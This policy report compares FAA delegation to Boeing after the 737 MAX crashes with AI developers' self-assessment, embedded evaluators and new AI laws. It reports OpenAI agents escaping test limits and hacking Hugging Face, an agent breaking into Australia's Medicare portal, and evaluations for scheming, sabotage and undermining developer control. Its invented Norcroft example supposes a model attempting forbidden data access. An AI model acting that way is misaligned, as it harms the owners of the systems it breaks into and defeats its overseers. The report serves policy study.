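In 2005 the FAA expected to be less involved in choosing unit members, but the Act reversed this. Since January 2022 the FAA has had 30 days to approve or reject each person a design company proposes. It can withdraw its approval at any time, and it cannot hand the decision back to the company. Candidates need technical knowledge, good moral character and no recent serious enforcement action against them. The criteria do not include independence from the employer, since the Act requires every member to work for the company or one of its suppliers. The new process should keep out incompetent members, but it does not address their conflict of interest.

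The ban on interference has a similar gap. The U.S. Code now makes it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. But it defines interference as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats or harassment, or giving the member other duties that conflict with the role. A manager who quietly passed over a troublesome engineer for promotion would probably not be breaking the law. Members must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and reports its findings to the FAA.

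The rules on communication are stronger. At companies that make airliners or their engines, the FAA must give unit members advisers who talk to them regularly and monitor their work. This restores an arrangement that individual designees had before the ODA programme. The Act also requires an audit of every ODA at least once every seven years. The 737 MAX took about five years to certify, so a whole aircraft programme could fit between two audits, although the FAA must also carry out regular inspections.

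#### The people at the FAA

The $27 million a year was modest. At $200,000 each a year, it would pay for 135 specialists, about a tenth of the Aircraft Certification Service's staff in 2019. Congress authorised another $10 million a year for training.

The Act also barred the FAA from paying employees bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. When specialists and a manufacturer disagree, the FAA's head of aviation safety must now decide the appeal in writing, and nobody at the agency may discuss the case privately with the company until then. These appeal rules would have made the disputes over the rudder cable and the 787's wings easier to trace. They might not have changed the results, because the head of aviation safety was Ali Bahrami, who saw no serious red flags after the first crash.

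The Eno Center for Transportation noted that the Act did not change the basic framework of certification. The FAA can still delegate most compliance findings, and manufacturers can still amend old certificates. The FAA must now convene a team of specialists, who can come from other agencies such as NASA, for each application for a new type certificate. This is one of the more promising reforms, but it would not have applied to the 737 MAX because Boeing had applied for an amended certificate.

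Congress therefore legislated against faults in the American arrangement, the FAA's supervision and Boeing's behaviour, without rejecting delegation in principle. It dealt with missing information much more thoroughly than with the company's power over unit members.

### The expert panel

Section 103 of the Act ordered the FAA to convene 24 experts to review companies that design and build large airliners under an ODA. The experts came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other companies with ODAs. The FAA had to convene them within 30 days, but they first met on 1 March 2023, more than two years late. The agency was also slow to require manufacturers to have safety management systems. It published its proposed rule in January 2023, the month the final rule was due.

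The panel's 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and the results of seven surveys by the company and its unions. It also interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA for at least an hour each. A finding needed the support of 10 members and a recommendation needed 18, or three-quarters of the panel, so no single group could have passed a recommendation alone.

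Boeing was the only company that fitted the Act's definition, so the panel could not compare Boeing's unit members with another company's. Boeing also arranged the interview logistics, and some employees said its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. One panel member managed an FAA office that oversaw the company. These circumstances probably made people more guarded, which gives more reason to suspect that the panel missed problems than that it exaggerated them.

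#### How independent were unit members?

In 2021 Boeing separated administration of its ODA from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave unit members an ombudsperson to advise them. The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not ended them, particularly in decisions about pay and the ranking of staff for furloughs.

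Some members reported that managers had treated them differently or had made changes to their assignments that the members had not requested. An engineering member's company supervisor, who had authority over the member's pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of the member's work for the FAA. The reorganisation was only partly carried out in practice, as some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

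Little of this looks like the "blatant or egregious" conduct that Congress had outlawed. Boeing could largely obey the new law and still give its unit members good reasons to avoid conflict.

The panel did not publish how many members reported such experiences, so its findings cannot show whether the problem had shrunk since the earlier surveys. The panel also asked Boeing for measurements of how well the reforms to the unit were working, but the company produced none. Product safety made up about 4% of its executives' annual bonus for 2022.

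FAA staff also told the panel about cases in which the agency's managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA team supervising them, without consulting either. Presumably the unit members had taken a position that Boeing disliked, and the managers gave way. The panel did not say how many such cases there were or when they happened, so some may predate the Act. But they suggest that a decision does not necessarily become stricter when it moves from the company to the government.

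Boeing and the FAA were also losing experienced people. The panel thought Boeing's unit had enough staff for the moment but was becoming less experienced, partly because senior employees had left or retired during the pandemic. FAA employees described the same problem in the teams that oversaw Boeing. This weakens the argument that delegation draws on the industry's superior expertise, but the FAA was in no better position to take over the work.

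### The FAA does the final inspections

The authority that the FAA took from Boeing after the crashes concerned finished aircraft. In 2019 it stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in 2020 it announced that its own staff would review each newly built 737 MAX in person. In 2022 it also stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates for the 787 because of production quality problems.

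The FAA took back airworthiness inspections but left Boeing's authority over designs largely alone. The unit still had more than 1,000 members when the expert panel examined it, and some of them approved designs and witnessed tests. The FAA had a practical reason to take back the inspections, since aircraft built during the grounding needed the corrected software and wiring. But it was a strange response to MCAS, because inspection was the task that had least to do with the crashes. MCAS was a design fault, which an airworthiness inspection is not meant to catch.

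The withdrawal did show that the FAA could do some of the delegated work itself. Its inspectors issued the certificate for every new 737 MAX for nearly five years after the aircraft returned to service. But checking finished aircraft takes far less specialised knowledge than assessing a new flight-control system, so this is weak evidence that the FAA could also take back design approvals.

#### The door plug

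On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 as the aircraft climbed away from Portland, Oregon. According to Flying's *DOT Audit*, the panel had been badly fitted, nobody was seriously injured, and the crew landed safely.

The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) confirms that the aircraft was a new 737 MAX 9. The FAA had kept the authority to certify all new 737 MAX aircraft and did not return any of it to Boeing until September 2025, so an FAA inspector, not a member of Boeing's unit, must have issued this aircraft's certificate.

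Final inspection is a poor way to find such a fault. By then the cabin wall covers the panel, and an inspector cannot take a finished airliner apart, so they have to trust the factory's records of what workers opened, removed and put back. A unit member would have seen the same aircraft and records, so FAA inspectors were not necessarily worse. The accident shows that a government certificate offers little protection when the records don't reveal an earlier mistake. FAA engineers had been in much the same position with MCAS.

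#### Who was watching the factories?

The FAA was also responsible for overseeing production, and did so badly. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, concluded that those processes were not effective. Leaders of the transport committees in both houses of Congress had requested the audit. AIN reported that the FAA did not use data to decide what to audit and did not design its audits to give a comprehensive picture.

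Shepardson (2024), in *US says FAA oversight of Boeing production 'not effective'*, reported that the FAA had no effective system for overseeing Boeing's individual factories. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Faulted for Weak Oversight of Boeing* reported the most basic criticism, that the FAA had not made sure Boeing and its suppliers could produce parts matching the approved design. The auditors made 16 recommendations.

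These were failures in the FAA's own work. Its inspectors were examining every finished 737 MAX while the agency had no good way to decide which parts of the factory most needed their attention. In 2015 the inspector general had criticised the FAA for targeting its ODA oversight poorly, so the weakness affected both delegated and direct supervision.

Boeing's production had serious problems too. In a May 2024 employee survey, only 47% of respondents responded favourably to the statement "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). Some of the other 53% may have been neutral, but 47% is a poor result four months after a panel came off one of the company's aircraft. The subcommittee also concluded that Boeing was struggling to train its workers adequately.

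In July 2024, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) wrote to the FAA to ask whether its audits pointed to continuing production problems, ineffective oversight, or both. The evidence supports both. The chair also noted that an earlier letter, sent in January 2023, had not produced the same prompt response. The FAA began a special audit of Boeing only after the door plug failed.

The FAA then imposed a much stronger penalty than before, limiting Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency was also seeking $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, but one airliner sells for many times that amount. Under the limit, Boeing could not increase production until it had satisfied the FAA, so this time it had a commercial reason to meet the agency's demands.

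The FAA also told Boeing to produce a plan within 90 days that dealt with the special audit and the expert panel's recommendations. Boeing delivered it on 30 May 2024, according to the Department of Transportation. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, commissioned an independent analysis of possible reforms to delegation and quality control.

### Alternating weeks

On 29 September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends and check whether Boeing's employees could report problems without fear.

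On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that from 20 July Boeing could again certify all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as airworthy. It based the decision on eight months of "comparable production quality findings" from Boeing and the FAA (FAA, 2026). *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) also reported that their findings were similar.

This was only a weak version of the direct comparison between company and government staff that the debate over delegation has always lacked. In its announcement, the FAA did not give the number of aircraft, the number or seriousness of the faults, or how large a difference would have counted against Boeing. The arrangement had also been running for more than nine months, and the FAA did not explain why it cited only eight.

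The schedule was public, so everyone involved knew whether it was the FAA's week or Boeing's. Boeing's unit members also knew that the company's authority depended on their performance in the trial. Boeing normally has an interest in passing aircraft quickly, but during the trial it had an equally good reason to look strict. Similar findings from Boeing and the FAA in those months are therefore weak evidence of how the unit will behave when nobody is comparing it with the FAA and deliveries are late.

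Similar findings also could not show what both sides had missed. If neither an FAA inspector nor a unit member can see behind the cabin wall, neither will report a fault there, and their findings will match. A better trial would have had both examine the same aircraft without seeing each other's results, or included aircraft with known faults.

The numbers were probably too small as well. At about 40 new 737 MAX aircraft a month, eight months would give some 320 aircraft, or 160 for each side. Suppose that 10% had a certain kind of fault, that FAA inspectors found all of them, and that unit members missed a third. The FAA would find about 16 and Boeing about 11. The standard deviation of the difference between two such counts is

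√(160 × 0.10 × 0.90 + 160 × 0.067 × 0.933) ≈ 5,

so a gap of five could easily be chance. For a rare fault the trial would be almost useless. If one aircraft in 1,000 had a dangerously loose panel, the chance that none of the 320 had one is

0.999³²⁰ ≈ 0.73.

Including the 787s would improve these odds only slightly.

Bryan Bedford, the FAA's head by 2026, gave a better argument for returning the authority, which was that inspectors could now spend more time finding problems earlier in production. This is sensible after the door-plug accident, and it could make aircraft safer even if unit members were slightly worse than FAA staff at the final check. But it depends on the FAA sending those inspectors to the right places, and the inspector general had found that the agency could not reliably do so.

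#### Why the trial says little about design approval

Unit members can probably resist pressure more easily when they check an aircraft against its drawings than when they judge a design's assumptions. A unit member could not have learned from a drawing that four seconds was too short for a pilot to recognise an MCAS failure. To object, the member would have had to question colleagues' reasoning, perhaps late in the project, when accepting the objection would have meant redesigning the software.

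The FAA never took back Boeing's general authority to make compliance findings, so it had no comparable trial of design approvals. It could run one by having its own engineers redo a random sample of the unit's compliance findings without knowing the original decisions. The sample would need to include assumptions about pilots as well as routine calculations, and the engineers would need the same access to Boeing's internal documents as unit members. This would be expensive, but it would test whether the company's employees reach different conclusions from the government's.

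When the FAA announced the return of the certificates, it described Boeing's ODA unit as "an independent group within the company". The announcement included evidence about the quality of Boeing's aircraft but none about the retaliation that the expert panel had described two years earlier.

### Oversight at the end of 2026

The FAA had already renewed Boeing's ODA as a whole for three years from 1 June 2025, so the next decision on it is due by the end of May 2028. In 2024 Congress extended the FAA's authorised funding for approving ODA unit members, $3 million a year, until 2028. It also extended the agency's briefings to Congress on those approvals, but reduced them from every 90 days to twice a year.

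The limit on 737 MAX production had risen to 47 a month by the summer of 2026. The FAA has kept direct control over some steps in Boeing's expansion. According to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026), in November the company still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line.

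## How do AI developers assess their own models, and who checks?

Boeing needed the FAA's certificate for the 737 MAX, regardless of how much of the work its own employees had done. As of December 2026, AI developers in the United States and the European Union need no public body's approval to train a general-purpose model, use it internally or release it. They decide for themselves whether the model is safe enough, following written procedures, and outsiders examine parts of the assessment.

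### From framework to system card

The *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets out the rules that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, follows for releasing models. It covers three areas in which a model's abilities could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated "High" if it could make existing ways of causing such harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

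For example, OpenAI's staff tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, in the three areas. Outside organisations also tested it on matters such as deception, offensive hacking and how long it could work unaided. OpenAI describes such outside tests as a supplement to the evaluations under its framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leaders, then reviewed the results and the safeguards.

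Under the framework, this group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High in that area and applied the extra safeguards.

The public learned of this from the system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that the developer writes and publishes with the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveyed AI companies, that it includes outside assessors' findings "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides which findings go in. The practice was much the same in July 2026, when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for its system card. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists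 strategic deception and sabotage among the behaviours the organisation looked for.

Outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, which is too late to catch harm during training or internal use. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo hoped to work inside AI companies, so it stood to benefit from the argument, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

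### How good are the developers' arguments?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed the sections on automated research. These sections cover the risk that models take over research and development, including building better AI, with catastrophic results.

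In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought too small and coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

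METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic had it seen only the report. Evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. Anthropic's conclusion was right, but METR did not accept the argument Anthropic had given for it.

METR could examine the argument closely because it saw more than the public did. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists, among other material, five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

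The gap between the public and private versions was more awkward in the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. One indicator in that version implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to twofold.

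In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez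 Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the organisations' assignments at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The two not already mentioned in this report are Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models as they work.

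| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, and how far AI is speeding up its research | Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run, with agreed access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions; what employees say needs confirmation |
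| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | OpenAI can request redactions; no publication about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can read a model's raw reasoning and many records of past tests, but OpenAI decides whether to grant any further requests.

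Other researchers were more critical. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

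Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

#### Who chooses and who pays

The developers choose their evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Possible precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working for a rival at the same time.

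At least two of the evaluators are working without a fee. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, equipment and workspace but does not pay it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment for an assessment METR published in November.

Other relationships are more commercial. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough that it may well meet these criteria, but its business includes helping clients adopt AI. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked much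 like contract work for OpenAI.

#### Who can stop a model

None of these evaluators is known to have the power to stop a release. Transluce's strongest recourse under its terms is to take a dispute about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This matters most for models OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce cannot publish anything about them.

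Anthropic made the most prominent recent decision to delay a model without an outside order. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wanted time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that more than 100 technical staff were moving to other work, including alignment.

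Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Anthropic chose the training delay itself and, for now, can also end it. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory in January, and he urged the federal government to take the power to pause training.

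### What the law requires

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must provide | Does a public body approve the model first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | Risk assessments and incident reports; signatories of the code also send a report on each model | No, but the European Commission can act afterwards |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, a published report on each new model, and incident reports | No |
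| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Internal controls and independent audits | No |
| UK testing | Voluntary | Access to the model | No |

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a safety report when they bring a model to market, and in most cases must have independent evaluators test the model.

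The developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to accept the report. But the Commission can evaluate a model itself and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. The EU therefore has more power than the American states to remove a dangerous model, but it would normally use that power after release.

SB 53 relies mainly on publication. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish their safety frameworks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and any role outside evaluators played in it. They must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law bars materially false or misleading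 statements about these risks and protects employees who report them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's law is similar, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one occurred, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

In the newest federal step, President Trump and AI executives signed an accord on 29 September 2026. Six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns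 day of accelerating ambition*. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, tests models before release. In December 2026 the British government told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). But the institute depends on developers' cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that, three months before the government's statement, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing.

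### What governments were told, and when

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

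The reporting laws might not have shortened the delay. Most incidents covered by SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in with minor effects would probably not qualify. Companies that sign the EU code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the AI Office within five days. Neither measure would have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

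The Hugging Face attack raised the same problem in Britain. In a September letter, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the minister for AI which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, 2026).

Governments can also have trouble seeing the evidence behind an independent assessment. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Scores on the benchmark METR used were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and had held about fifteen interviews.

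METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, particularly for a company worried about the pace of AI, but the redactions left outsiders to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

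A House of Commons committee asked for the full version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day, arguing that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

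## What would each diagnosis mean for AI self-assessment?

AI developers have their own staff assess their models, much as Boeing's unit members assessed Boeing's design. The lesson for developers from the 737 MAX depends on which level failed. If Boeing's dishonesty was the cause, developers can keep assessing their own models under the threat of punishment. If nobody can fairly judge an employer's product, developers should not assess their own models at all.

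| Diagnosis | Who assesses the model | Rules to add | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's conduct | The developer | Penalties for deception, whistleblower protection, safety management | They do little about honest mistakes |
| The FAA's oversight | The developer, under a public body's supervision | Enough public experts, who use their powers | Experts are scarce and expensive |
| The US arrangement | The developer for routine risks, a public body for new or severe ones | Approval of assessors, direct channels to the regulator, reassessment after changes | Slower releases |
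| The principle of delegation | Someone outside the company | A ban on developers approving their own models | Outsiders know less about the model |

Each row of the table adds to the rules in the rows above it. A public body with plenty of engineers would still want to punish companies that lied to it, and an outside assessor would still need employees to speak freely.

### Rules for a dishonest developer

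A fine deters a company only if it outweighs the gain from cheating, after allowing for the chance of getting away with it. Boeing estimated that it had saved $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training. If a company in that position expected regulators to catch it one time in four, the fine would have to exceed

$243.6 million ÷ 0.25 ≈ $974 million.

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Lawsuits could add to the deterrent. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues for strong liability rules for AI, citing aviation's requirements for documentation and outside validation of software as a model. But Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, points out that when an AI application causes harm, it is hard to tell a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it. Insurers also have little past data for pricing the risk.

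Whistleblower protection would have to cover pay and assignments as well as dismissal, since Boeing's unit members worried about those too. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the chain of managers who want to ship the product. It also proposes an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one in American aviation. The unit member who asked in 2016 whether pilots could cope with repeated MCAS activations might have got further under such rules, because Boeing's answer would not have been final.

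The same paper makes the best case against relying on punishment. "Normalisation of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happened at NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on the rocket boosters, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, without anyone having to lie. Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are drifting in the same way, as each release without a catastrophe lowers the standard of proof for the next.

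This fits Boeing's engineers, who sincerely regarded MCAS as a small addition to a system with a long safe record. No penalty for deception would have changed their minds. It fits much less well with the technical pilots who hid the low-speed version. Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence on AI companies is equally consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. They suggest testing whether developers revise their safety policies when new safety information appears or when a competitor makes a move.

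### Rules for a weak regulator

If the FAA had adequate powers but used them badly, the main lesson for AI is to staff the regulator properly and make it act on what it finds. More inspectors would not be enough if the American rules themselves were at fault.

Several rules follow from specific failures in aviation certification. A public body would approve the employees who sign off a developer's assessments, considering both their competence and their independence, which Congress left out in 2020. Those employees would have to report serious hazards, whereas Boeing's unit members were only permitted to. The public body would itself judge new or potentially catastrophic risks, as the FAA does with retained items. It would also need to know when an assessment had gone out of date.

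*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for American federal rules, contains some of this. Government agencies would define AI hazard levels within six months and set the safeguards for each, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. One of its models is the Pentagon, which stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. Being close to the work helps, but the FAA already had an office dedicated to Boeing, and the agency's engineers still misunderstood MCAS. Examiners inside an AI company would also need enough experience to understand what they saw, and managers who would back them.

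Deciding what counts as a change is hard. The FAA's guidance did not treat new software as a substantial change. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which is about companies that modify models built by others, gives one example of a threshold, which is further training that uses more than 10% of the original computing power. Such a rule is easy to enforce, but a model can become much more dangerous without further training if someone gives it more resources.

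The paper also notes that compliance burdens small companies most, and that there may be too few experts to write and review safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A less burdensome option is for the original developer to leave a "buffer" in its assessment for the modifications it expects. Small changes would then not need a new assessment, as long as the developer predicted them correctly.

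### An invented example

Norcroft is an imaginary AI developer, and all the figures about it are invented. In March its safety team assesses a new model that writes and runs computer code. In tests the model attempts something forbidden, such as copying data it has no permission to see, in one task out of 10,000. The planned product asks a person to approve every command, and the team estimates that these reviewers would stop 99 out of 100 such attempts. The chance that one gets through is therefore

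1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per task.

This just meets the limit Norcroft has set itself, so the company judges the model safe.

Three weeks before release, the product team gives the model a web browser and access to customers' cloud accounts. It also lets the model work for eight hours without approval, because trial customers had complained about constant approval requests. Nobody reopens the March assessment, since the model itself has not changed. But that assessment relied on human reviewers to cut the chance of a forbidden action by a factor of 100. Without them, the chance goes back to 1 in 10,000, a hundred times Norcroft's limit, even if the new tools do not make the model more likely to misbehave. At a million tasks a day, that is about 100 forbidden actions a day instead of one.

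As with MCAS, the assessment was reasonable for the version it described, and it relied on people to catch the system's errors. But Norcroft can switch off the browser in minutes, whereas grounding the 737 MAX idled 385 aircraft. Switching it off helps only if someone notices the problem, and it doesn't undo what the model has already done.

#### Would punishment catch it?

Penalties for deception would probably not apply to the change, because nobody has lied. The safety team believes its assessment, and the product team may not know that the assessment included the approvals. The law might apply if Norcroft published the March assessment as a description of the product it released, but by then customers would be using the model. Whistleblower protection helps only if an employee knows about both the calculation and the new design.

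A safety management system has a better chance. It would list human approval as a safeguard and require a review, perhaps a few days' work, before anyone removed it. But Norcroft would decide how serious the result was, with the release three weeks away. Boeing did not share its own revised hazard assessment.

#### Would a stronger regulator catch it?

| Rule | Effect on Norcroft | How it could fail | Cost |
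|---|---|---|---|
| Reassessment after changes | New tools and the loss of human approval each cancel the March result | Norcroft does not report the change | More tests and a later release |
| Public control of new or severe risks | Public experts test the 99-in-100 estimate, and must agree before Norcroft drops the reviewers | The experts accept a poor argument | Delay, and more people who know the company's secrets |
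| A direct channel and a duty to report | A safety employee tells the regulator that the safeguard has gone | The employee does not know | Some false alarms |
| Approval of assessors | The person who signs off is harder to pressure | Nobody tells that person about the change | Vetting |
| Enough public experts | Someone has time to compare the product with its assessment | A spot check misses this product | Salaries |

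The reassessment rule matters most. It should cover tools, permissions and human supervision as well as training, because Norcroft used no extra computing power and so would not have exceeded a 10% limit.

The expense depends on how often developers make changes like this. Suppose there are six developers, each makes 20 such changes a year, and each review occupies four experts for three weeks. That comes to

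6 × 20 × 4 × 3 = 1,440 weeks of work,

or about 32 experts working 45 weeks a year. A regulator would have much else to do. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, roughly estimated that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. If 300 people cost $500,000 each, to compete with industry pay, the bill would be $150 million a year. That is more than five times what Congress authorised for recruiting and keeping FAA specialists after the crashes.

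#### Would an outside assessor catch it?

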